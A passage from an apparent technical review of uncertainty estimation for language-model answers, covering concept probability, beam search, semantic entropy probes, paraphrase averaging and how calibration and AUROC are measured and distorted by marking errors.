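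Beam search has a smaller error than the standard error of random sampling whenever m > M/(M + 1), a threshold of 0.909 for ten beams. The difference between the beams and the other strings adds variance to random sampling, so the standard error is at least |a − b|√(m(1 − m)/M). The error of beam search is below this bound whenever 1 − m < m/M, which is the same condition rearranged.

On TriviaQA, ten beams from a small Gemma model passed the original threshold of 0.842 for 22.7% of questions. The share fell from 40.9% for the shortest answers to 2.2% for the longest. Fewer questions would pass a threshold of 0.909. Beam search can be more accurate than sampling below either threshold if the concept has a similar share of the probability inside and outside the beams.

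The two methods can give quite different estimates. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, and the correct answer is breast cancer. The string "breast cancer" appeared in three of ten random samples. In the beams it had a probability of 0.089 out of a total of 0.64, which gives an estimate of 0.14 if the string forms its own concept. The 0.36 of probability outside the beams could include other wordings of the same answer, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.089 to 0.45.

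Fadeeva and colleagues mainly tested a related score, the average dissimilarity between the answer shown and the alternatives. They measured how well this score helps a system reject bad answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. Beam search raised the average result over six datasets for all six models, for example from 0.505 to 0.543 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and from 0.477 to 0.478 for the Qwen 3 8B base model. The advantage nearly disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. On TriviaQA, about five beams gave most of the benefit.

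Semantic entropy's average score with the Gemma base model rose from 0.401 to 0.472 when it was computed from beams. But only the beam version weights concepts by their probability, so some of the gain may come from the weighting rather than from beam search.

The beam-weighted concept total still estimates concept probability, and does so well when the beams cover nearly all of the probability. The dissimilarity score does not estimate concept probability, because it averages graded similarities, as semantic density does. A mixed method keeps the exact probabilities of a few beams and divides the remaining probability evenly among random samples from outside them. This removes the systematic error in principle, but it did not consistently beat plain beam search in the paper's tests.

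### Steering the model towards other meanings

Beam search can fill its places with different wordings of one answer. Aichberger and colleagues instead look for replies that mean something else, using the forced tokens and importance weights described in the previous section. To choose which token to replace, they combine three scores:

- how much the original token contributes to the meaning of the reply
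- how far the replacement is likely to change that meaning
- how probable the replacement is, given the text before it

In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" doesn't change the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" does. An entailment classifier provides the first two scores, and the language model provides the third.

On CoQA, ten replies generated this way contained 74% more concepts than ten ordinary samples. The method also used 15% to 33% less computation, depending on the dataset, because it doesn't have to regenerate the text before the replaced token. When the same entropy formula was applied to both sets of replies, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.78–0.90 with ordinary sampling to 0.88–0.96 with this method. The gain was less than 0.01 on TriviaQA and almost zero on CoQA.

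With correct importance weights, the method still estimates concept probability. But finding more concepts doesn't guarantee a better estimate, because the extra ones may have very little probability.

### Adding up similar tokens in one reply

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, avoid repeated sampling by looking at the tokens that the model could have chosen while it wrote a single reply. Before any questions arrive, they group the tokens in the vocabulary by the similarity of their embeddings. "TV" and "television" might share a group. At each step of the reply, they add up the probabilities of two kinds of token: those in the same group as the chosen token, and those that match the beginning of the remaining text. For example, "tele" matches if the remaining text is "television". If Tᵢ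 is this set of tokens at step i, the confidence is

The expression is Π Σ p(t | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where the sum is over all tokens t in Tᵢ and the product is over all steps i.

On Natural Questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised AUROC from 0.770 for plain sequence probability to 0.827. Nearly all the gain came from the embedding groups. On TriviaQA with the same model, where sequence probability already reached 0.891, the gain was 0.011. The method added 98% less computation than an earlier one that also uses a single reply but checks the alternatives with an entailment classifier.

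The product can be lower or higher than the concept's probability. It can be too low because the method follows one reply and misses wordings with a different structure. In the first Paris model, where "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, a reply of "Paris" would score only about 0.5 if "It" is in a different group. The product can also be too high when replies with different meanings begin with the same token. Suppose the first token is "television" with probability 0.4, "TV" with 0.1 or "tele" with 0.2, and half of the replies that begin with "tele" continue as "telephone". The score includes all 0.7, but the concept's probability is only 0.6. First-token concept mass has the same problem.

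The embedding groups also ignore context, so one group may contain words that mean different things in the reply. Cao and colleagues don't test whether the scores match accuracy, and suggest recalibrating them if necessary.

### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it processes each token. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy is high or low. They drew ten replies to each training question, calculated the semantic entropy, and chose a cut-off to separate high values from low ones. Training didn't require known correct answers, and the trained probe can be used without further sampling.

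The probes predicted which questions had high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could use them to decide whether to answer. The highest AUROCs, for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, may partly reflect the many yes–no questions in that dataset, which allow few different answers. A probe can do well just by recognising these questions.

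Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without such passages.

The main alternative to an entropy probe is a probe that predicts directly whether an answer is correct. The two did about equally well on datasets used in training. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than calculating semantic entropy from ten new replies.

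The output is the probability that semantic entropy is above the cut-off, so an output of 0.9 means high uncertainty. It isn't the probability of a concept, and it doesn't identify the answer the model would give most often.

### Offering the answers back as options

Another method, from 2026, still uses sampling but gets more information from each sample. It groups a few replies by meaning, turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question, and uses the probability the model gives each option as the confidence in that answer. Two additional samples were enough for competitive results.

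Each option stands for a whole group, so probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. But listing the options changes the prompt, so the resulting probabilities aren't the concept probabilities under the original prompt. A model might name Paris in six of ten free replies and then choose it with probability 0.95 when the only other option is Rome. Both figures can be correct, but the second measures how strongly the model prefers Paris to Rome. No option covers an answer that never appeared in the samples, however probable it was, unless the designer adds a choice such as "none of these".

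## Is concept probability unaffected by phrasing and length?

Turning sampled answers into multiple-choice options changes their probabilities because it changes the prompt. Concept probability is supposed to ignore differences in wording, but that could mean three things:

- It doesn't depend on how the model words its answer.
- It doesn't depend on how long the answer is.
- It doesn't depend on how the user words the question.

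For a fixed prompt, concept probability by definition does not depend on the wording or length of the answer, provided that the grouping rule is correct and the sum covers every possible reply. It may still change when the question is reworded.

### Why the wording and length of the answer drop out

The probability of a string s that belongs to concept c is the product of two factors:

p(s | x) = p(c | x) × p(s | c, x)

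The first factor is the probability that the model gives this answer in any wording. The second is the probability that it uses this particular wording when it gives this answer. The second factors add up to 1 over all the strings in the concept, so the string probabilities add up to p(c | x) however the model divides that probability among them.

In the first Paris model, "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, so the concept has 0.9. If further training moved 0.3 from the shorter string to the longer one, their probabilities would become 0.2 and 0.7, and the concept would still have 0.9. The same argument covers length, since length is one aspect of wording. If the model instead spread the 0.9 evenly over 9,000 full sentences that all give the answer Paris, each sentence would have a probability of only 0.0001, but the concept would still have 0.9.

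The argument covers only shifts of probability between wordings of the same answer. If training a model to write longer answers also makes it say London instead of Paris more often, the probability of Paris falls, as it should. Concept probability can also correlate with length across questions, because hard questions may lead to both longer answers and more disagreement among the model's answers.

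Estimating concept probability by counting sampled replies is also unaffected by phrasing and length, whatever the sample size. For example, the chance that six of ten replies say Paris depends only on the concept probability of Paris, not on how many wordings the answer has or how long they are.

### Where the guarantee fails in practice

Longer answers contain more details that a grouping rule can use to separate them. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether a system can use semantic entropy to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. In one of their examples, every sampled answer names Canberra, but the added details split the answers into separate groups and push the entropy close to its maximum. They fixed this by grouping short extracted answers instead of full replies.

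A strict rule for grouping replies can bring back the length penalty that concept probability is meant to remove. Suppose every reply names Canberra, and each of three optional facts appears in half of the replies, independently of the others. Two replies entail each other only if they include the same facts, so requiring entailment in both directions creates 2³ = 8 equally likely groups. The top-concept confidence is then 0.125 even though the city is always the same, and each further optional fact halves it.

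In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the model's answers to a question and the number of groups those answers formed. Grouping can go wrong even when answers are fairly short, since this model's answers averaged only 4.1 words across five datasets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. But the correlation doesn't show how many of the extra groups were mistakes, because questions with long answers may also produce more real disagreement.

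When every reply forms its own group, as in the example of the ten biographies, the score is the same whether the replies are nearly identical or contradictory. Nguyen and colleagues replace the groups with graded similarities between all pairs of replies. Their score ranked answers better than semantic entropy did, but it doesn't estimate the probability of any answer.

Length normalisation makes an answer look more probable when it is padded with predictable words. Suppose a model answers "Paris" half the time, in one token, and otherwise names London in a five-token sentence whose last four tokens are almost certain. Length normalisation raises the London sentence's likelihood from 0.5 to 0.87, so London's estimated probability is 0.64 instead of 0.5.

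Sums of likelihoods without length normalisation have the opposite bias in small samples, because they leave out wordings that haven't appeared. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so more of their probability tends to be left out. Suppose an answer has probability 0.6, spread evenly over sixty wordings, and a rival answer has a single wording with probability 0.4. If ten replies contain six different wordings of the first answer and four copies of the rival, the first answer's estimated probability is only 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* also warns that semantic entropy may inherit a dependence on length from the sequence probabilities used to compute it.

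*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, notes that small samples also make semantic entropy look too low. An estimate based on counts from ten replies can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if the model has twenty equally likely answers and a true entropy of 3.00 nats.

### Grouped scores still correlate with length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the correlation between answer length and several uncertainty scores for two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A positive correlation means that longer answers tend to receive higher uncertainty scores. The scores include perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and Eigenscore, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled replies differ.

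| Uncertainty score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Eigenscore | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Grouping answers by meaning didn't remove the correlation between semantic entropy and length. But wrong answers also tended to be longer, so part of that correlation helps detect errors. For Mistral, the average length of ten replies predicted errors almost as well as semantic entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.713 compared with 0.732. The gap was larger for Llama, at 0.721 compared with 0.773. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much semantic entropy adds beyond length.

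Vashurin and colleagues came closer to separating bias from useful information, though they didn't test semantic entropy. One of their scores measures the average word overlap between sampled replies. In Llama 3.1 8B's translations, the slope of uncertainty against length, on normalised scales, was between −0.15 and 0.09 when uncertainty was measured by word overlap and between 0.33 and 0.52 when it was measured by sequence probability.

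They then subtracted the length trend from each score. For translations, this improved the ability of sequence probability to reject bad outputs by 0.09 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The gain for word overlap between replies was at most 0.01, so this measure of agreement had little harmful length bias to remove.

On school mathematics problems, the slopes for word overlap rose to 0.22 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy fell with length on these problems, so some increase in uncertainty was appropriate. Word overlap also falls when two solutions reach the same final answer in different words, but a concept probability based on that answer wouldn't change.

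### Rewording the question

A reworded question is a new prompt, x′, so the concept probabilities p(c | x) and p(c | x′) come from two different distributions. The definition does not require any relation between them. A model might answer Paris with probability 0.9 when asked "What is the capital of France?" and 0.6 when asked "Which city is France's capital?", and both figures would be correct for their own prompts.

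Asking for a full sentence instead of one word also changes the prompt, which can change both the concept probabilities and how well they match accuracy. A model that responded only to the meaning of a question would give the same probabilities for every wording, but real models may not. Dixon found that the measurement stayed mostly stable under ordinary paraphrases but shifted when the order of the evidence changed.

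Rewording a question can change many of a model's answers even when the model is fairly accurate. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested medical models that answer questions about images. On PadChest, a set of chest X-rays, rewording flipped 74% of one model's predictions, although the model was 78.7% accurate. Further training cut the flips to 13%. In the retrained model, the entropy of the answer distribution for a single wording predicted which answers would flip, with an AUROC of 0.823.

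*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options across different wordings of the same sentence. It measured the shifts with KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence was below 0.15 for some models without instruction tuning, above 0.5 for a Qwen base model and above 1 for the instruction-tuned Dolly models.

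However, the Qwen model ranked the options much more consistently across wordings than the other models did. Its rank correlation was above 0.73, while the other models averaged below 0.2. A low divergence alone doesn't mean that a model's answers are stable, because a model that gives every option nearly the same probability can have a low divergence and still change its top answer often.

### Sampling over paraphrases

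If the wording of a question affects the answer, a system can sample replies to several wordings and combine them. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For example, they rewrote "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They kept the total number of replies constant and varied the number of paraphrases. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with GPT-3.5, on a 100-point scale.

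| Replies | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to one wording | 75.6 | 60.2 |
| 1 to each of 6 wordings | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| 12 to one wording | 80.1 | 61.1 |
| 3 to each of 4 wordings | 83.1 | 62.4 |
| 2 to each of 6 wordings | 82.0 | 63.3 |

On TriviaQA, six replies to six wordings of a question did as well by AUROC as twelve replies to a single wording. Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

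They report that paraphrasing didn't reduce accuracy and raised AUROC more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message, which gives the model general instructions. Varying the temperature also raised AUROC but reduced accuracy.

Using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC much more for an instruction-tuned model than for its base model. Cox and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama 2 7B using their own score, which measures how widely the embeddings of the replies are spread. With twelve replies, the instruction-tuned model's AUROC rose from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base model's rose only from 87.5 to 88.1 and from 77.8 to 77.9, respectively.

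They also calculated the share of the spread that came from differences between paraphrases. On TriviaQA, with six replies to each of two wordings, this share was 38.0% for the instruction-tuned model and 34.0% for the base model. They estimate that chance alone would produce 16.7%.

These shares are weaker evidence than the AUROC gains. The formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant makes the share 50% when all the replies agree exactly. If the reported figures are averages over questions, a model that gives unanimous answers more often could look more sensitive to wording for that reason alone.

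New wordings of a question are worth more than repeated replies to one wording, partly because they reduce sampling error more. Suppose an answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under four wordings, an average of 0.6. Twelve replies to one randomly chosen wording estimate this average with a standard error of 0.35. If the wording is instead chosen at random for each reply, the standard error falls to 0.14. Even unlimited replies to a single wording would leave an error of 0.33, because most of the error comes from the choice of wording.

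### What an average over paraphrases estimates

Cox and colleagues treat the plain average as the model's true distribution for the meaning of the question. In the notation used here, it is

p̄(c) = (1/m) Σ p(c | xᵢ), with the sum running over m wordings xᵢ of the question.

Giving equal weight to every wording of a question assumes that each is equally likely. The theorem from ergodic theory cited in support of the method shows only that the sampling procedure converges to the average, and doesn't justify the equal weights. People ask for the capital of France in a few common ways far more often than in others, so an average weighted by actual use could be quite different.

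When a model writes the paraphrases, the average also depends on which wordings that model tends to produce. The same applies to *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025), which rewords the question before sampling and grouping answers. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that its score may get worse if the paraphrases change the meaning or are too similar. Its tests with six versions of each input took about 23 to 83 times as long as running the model on a single input.

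An answer's average probability over paraphrases of a question is the probability that a user gets that answer only if the system picks a wording at random before answering. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.7 under the user's own wording but an average of 0.4 over paraphrases. The model would give this user the answer in about seven runs out of ten. The gap between 0.7 and 0.4 shows that the answer depends heavily on the wording, which may be a warning that it is wrong.

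Averaging over wordings also tends to lower confidence, because the top probability in the average can't exceed the average of the wordings' top probabilities. If one wording gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and another reverses the figures, the top probability is 0.9 for each wording, but the average gives both cities 0.5. Lower confidence improves calibration if the model is overconfident, but worsens it if the model is underconfident.

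### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

A confidence score should ignore changes in wording, but it should respond when the answer itself changes. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence scores for both properties, using eleven models and four sets of questions. They used three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score across ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
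- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score among equivalent replies to the same prompt.
- Sensitivity is the average gap between two differences in score: the difference between replies with different meanings and the difference between equivalent replies.

To measure stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten replies per question and compared the largest and smallest groups. The table shows five of the scores on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which covers popular and obscure subjects. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right. P(IK) and SAPLMA are probes that predict correctness from hidden states, P(IK) at the end of the question and SAPLMA at the end of the answer. Each cell gives the SciQ figure first.

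| Confidence score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| SAPLMA | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.21, 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Stated percentage | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |

A score can have high robustness and stability simply because it barely changes. P(IK) uses only the question, so it gives every answer to a question the same score, which makes it perfectly stable but not at all sensitive. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only the difficulty of each question had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0. A score can therefore do well on calibration and discrimination tests without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

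The robustness test is also narrower than its name suggests. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction, not the question, and compared scores only when the new instruction produced an answer equivalent to the original. This excludes cases where rewording changed the answer.

Xia and colleagues left out sampling-based methods because both the methods and the tests rely on several replies. They therefore report no figures for concept probability, but some results follow from its definition. If each reply's score is its concept's share of the sample, equivalent replies get the same score, and stability is 1 when the grouping is right. For groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1 replies, the contribution to sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For two groups of five, it is 0 because two different answers have the same share, a weakness that Xia and colleagues mention. Top-concept confidence and semantic entropy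 would always have a sensitivity of 0, since they give one value to the whole question.

Robustness has no such guarantee, and sampling error would lower it even if rewording had no effect on the model. If a concept had probability 0.7 under every instruction, estimates from ten replies per instruction would vary enough to lower robustness to about 0.86. That is below sequence likelihood's 0.94 on SciQ, so a fair comparison would need more replies or a correction for sampling error.

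## How is concept probability tested against whether answers are right?

A score can be robust to rewording and still be high on wrong answers. To check for this, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of questions with reference answers.
2. Compute the model's confidence on each question.
3. Pick one answer to each question and mark it right or wrong.
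4. Compare the confidences with the marks.

Nakkiran and colleagues measure top-concept confidence by counting replies sampled at temperature 1. They grade the top concept itself, which is correct if the reference answer belongs to it.

A model's calibration depends on which questions it is tested on. Suppose a test is half trivia and half law, and a model has confidence 0.7 on every question but gets 80% of the trivia questions and 60% of the law questions right. The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole test but not on either half.

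### Calibration error

Take a model that answers a hundred questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on sixty of them, and 48 of those answers (80%) are right. Its confidence is 0.5 on the other forty, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The most common summary, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the questions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

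ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here it is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.06.

Replacing both confidences with 0.68, the share of all hundred answers that are right, reduces the calibration error to zero, but the score can no longer separate the easier questions from the harder ones.

Lamb and colleagues tested the counting estimate with a Qwen model that answers about 94% of SQuAD questions correctly. The estimate's calibration error was only 0.051, but its AUROC was 0.534, barely better than chance. With a Mistral model on Natural Questions, the calibration error was much worse, at 0.300, but the AUROC was much better, at 0.722.

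Binning can both hide calibration errors and inflate them. Opposite errors within a bin cancel, so if fifty questions at 0.82 are 92% correct and fifty at 0.88 are 78% correct, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 shows no error. Chance differences also add up across bins instead of cancelling, because the gaps are absolute values. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 gets an average error of about 0.11 if each bin holds ten questions, and about 0.04 if each holds a hundred. Lamb and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of questions, which avoids nearly empty ones.

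Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version, SmoothECE, which has no bins. Write qᵢ for the confidence on question i, and cᵢ for its mark, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The smoothed error is

∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, qᵢ)(cᵢ − qᵢ)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1

where K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest when qᵢ is close to t and has a total of 1 over all t. At each confidence level t, the formula averages the gaps of the questions near that level, so the result no longer jumps when a question crosses the edge of a bin. In the worked example it is again 0.06, because only the questions at 0.9 contribute a gap.

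Part of any measured calibration error comes from the sampling rather than the model. When Lamb and colleagues raised the number of replies per question from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions, the calibration error fell, though it improved little beyond about ten replies, and the AUROC hardly changed.

### Measures that depend on discrimination

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the mark:

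Brier score = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better. In the example, each right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01, each wrong one costs 0.81, and every answer at 0.5 costs 0.25, which averages to 0.202. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration + uncertainty − resolution

The calibration part is the squared gap, 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. The uncertainty part, 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, depends only on how often the model is right. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall 68%, and is 0.022 here. For a constant score of 0.68, the calibration part and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score is 0.218, which is worse than the original.

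AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. The 68 right and 32 wrong answers form 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 960 of them, and the two tie in 976. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (960 + 488) / 2,176, or 0.665.

Rejection accuracy is a system's accuracy when it answers only the questions on which it is most confident. The example model is 80% accurate on its top 60% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues also average this accuracy over all cut-offs and call the result AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve.

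The table compares the original scores with the constant score and with a corrected version that replaces 0.9 by 0.8.

| Measure | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.68 for all | 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.202 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| AUROC | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.665 |
| Accuracy on the top 60% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| AURAC | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

AUROC and rejection accuracy depend only on the order of the scores, so the correction changes neither. For the same reason, they can also be used to evaluate semantic entropy and other scores that aren't probabilities.

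AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If 68% of a model's answers are right, a perfect ranking reaches only 0.94, while a random ranking of answers from a model that is 95% accurate gets 0.95. AURAC values can therefore be compared only between confidence scores for the same answers.

Lamb and colleagues checked whether the choice of calibration measure matters. Their alternative measure fits the best non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy, then calculates how much the Brier score would fall if the curve's values replaced the original confidences. In the worked example, the score would fall from 0.202 to 0.196, a difference of 0.006. They ranked five ways of setting or adjusting the token probabilities for the Qwen model. Switching measures changed a method's rank by an average of 0.11 places on TriviaQA and 0.06 on Natural Questions, but by 1.37 on SQuAD, where the methods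 were nearly tied.

### Which answer to grade

A tester can grade the top concept, one sampled reply, or an answer the model generates separately. The choice affects the result even if the model is perfect.

Suppose a fully calibrated model gives one answer probability 0.6 and another 0.4 on every question in a set. The first answer is then right on 60% of the questions and the second on the other 40%. If the tester grades the top concept, accuracy is 60%, which matches the confidence. If the tester grades one random reply per question, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, so the top-concept confidence of 0.6 looks too high even though the model is calibrated. The mismatch arises because some of the graded replies give the second answer but are compared with the confidence in the first. Giving each graded reply the probability of its own concept, 0.6 or 0.4, removes the mismatch.

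Generating the answer separately with greedy decoding can cause the same problem, because that answer doesn't always express the most probable concept. If greedy decoding produced the less likely answer on a fifth of these questions, regardless of which answer was right, accuracy would be 56%.

Much of the literature nevertheless grades a separate answer. Kuhn and colleagues graded an answer produced by greedy decoding, and Farquhar and colleagues graded one extra reply sampled at a temperature of 0.1. This suits a system that shows such an answer to its users, and comparing scores by AUROC is still fair as long as every score is tested on the same answers.

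Lamb and colleagues compared grading the top concept with grading a greedy answer. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, computed from counts of ten replies, for their Qwen model. Each cell gives the figure for the top concept, then the one for the greedy answer. The tuned temperatures, fitted on separate questions, were between 1.75 and 2.41.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Tuned temperature |
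|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766, 0.755 | 0.834, 0.833 | 0.853, 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693, 0.690 | 0.749, 0.749 | 0.769, 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.569, 0.590 | 0.666, 0.653 | 0.780, 0.707 |

Most of the differences are about 0.01 or less. The largest are on SQuAD, and they go in both directions. Lamb and colleagues conclude that grading the top concept gives better discrimination, but the evidence for this is weak. The model answers most SQuAD questions correctly, so each AUROC there is based on roughly 110 wrong answers out of 2,000. The published error bars show variation across repeated runs on the same questions and don't account for the choice of questions.

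A higher AUROC also doesn't necessarily mean a better system here, because the two columns are based on different answers. At a temperature of 1.75, the model may get some questions wrong that it would otherwise get right, with widely scattered replies to those questions. Such errors are easy to detect, so they would raise the AUROC even though the system had become less accurate.

The top concept is also graded leniently. It counts as right if any of up to four replies drawn from its group matches the reference. This helps avoid marking a right answer wrong because of odd phrasing. But if a large group wrongly mixes right and wrong replies in equal numbers, drawing four replies makes the concept count as right about 94% of the time, compared with half the time for a single reply.

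### How answers are marked

People can compare each answer with the reference answer, but this is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a program instead.

The simplest grading programs compare the answer's words with those of a reference answer. A common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). An answer often counts as correct if its F1 exceeds 0.5. This works for short answers but fails for full sentences. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the program drops "the" and finds one matching word in five. Precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33, so the program marks a correct answer wrong.

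Lamb and colleagues therefore apply several checks in turn. They remove any text after the first direct answer, then accept the answer if it contains a reference answer word for word. If it doesn't, they try approximate string matching, and finally F1 with the 0.5 cut-off. The word-for-word check correctly accepts the sentence about Paris, but it would also accept "It isn't Paris". Dates need separate treatment because these checks can reject a full date when the reference gives only the year.

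In a test on TriviaQA, this procedure and an entailment classifier agreed on 91% of answers. This agreement rate doesn't measure how often either is right.

The other common approach is to show a language model the question, the reference answer and the answer being marked, and ask whether the two answers mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 this way for sentence-length answers, after checking several automatic methods by hand and finding it the best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* compared seven marking methods with human judgements of 450 answers, each judged by four people. Language models used as judges agreed with people best. Methods based on overlap or embeddings often did poorly, largely because they need a cut-off, and the best cut-off varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. A bad cut-off can give nearly every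 answer the same mark.

### What marking errors do to the results

Random marking errors are fairly harmless. Let α be the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and β the share of answers marked wrong that are really right. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, then on average

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α and β both at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.9 shrinks to 0.82 and one of 0.6 shrinks to 0.58. Good scores lose more than poor ones, but the order stays the same. (*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* calls the measured AUROC unbiased in this case, but it is biased towards 0.5.)

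Errors that correlate with the confidence score are worse, because they can change the order. The paper proves that any such shared bias distorts AUROC, and its main example is length. Suppose 70 of 100 short answers and 70 of 100 long answers are right, so length is unrelated to correctness. A marking program based on overlap rejects all the wrong answers but also half of the right long ones, so it marks 70 short answers and 35 long ones as right. A confidence score that is high for short answers and low for long ones then has an AUROC of 0.675, although its true AUROC is 0.5.

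Sequence probability benefits from this bias. Concept probability should be less affected, unless a strict grouping rule puts equivalent long answers in separate groups and so lowers their confidence scores. If the marking program then rejects the same answers, the low scores caused by grouping mistakes will appear to have predicted errors correctly.

Models used as judges are less prone to length bias, but they may share other biases with a confidence score. The paper describes two risks. The judge may react to the style in which a model states its confidence, and the same language model may both compute the score and mark the answers. The second risk can affect sampling methods if the same model groups the replies and judges them, since it could make the same mistake about two answers in both tasks.

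Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, studied how common automated marking is and how much harm it does. They surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from 2020 to 2026. Of these, 61 used automated marking, and only 14 of the 61 checked it against human judgement. The most common method was a judging model, used in 39% of papers, followed by word overlap in 28%.

The experiment used 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. Four Llama and Qwen models answered them by greedy decoding, and a person marked every answer. The AUROC of seven confidence scores was then computed, once with the human marks and once with the marks of each automated judge. The judges were grouped by their F1 in identifying right answers: good above 0.7, medium from 0.3 to 0.7, and bad below 0.3.

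Even good judges changed how well the confidence scores appeared to perform. With Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence was the best score by human marks, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it lost 0.11 on average under good judges and 0.22 under medium ones. Semantic entropy, which ranked fourth with 0.76, lost only 0.03 under both. With Qwen 7B, bad judges raised the AUROC of predictive entropy, the worst score by human marks, from 0.67 to about 0.96, which put it at or near the top.

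Ilia and Aziz emphasise that marking errors hurt the most informative scores most. By the formula above, random errors would produce some of this pattern. Selection probably adds to it, because the best of seven scores tested on a hundred answers is likely to lead partly by luck. Neither explains the jump from 0.67 to 0.96, which requires errors correlated with the confidence score, since random errors can only pull an AUROC towards 0.5.

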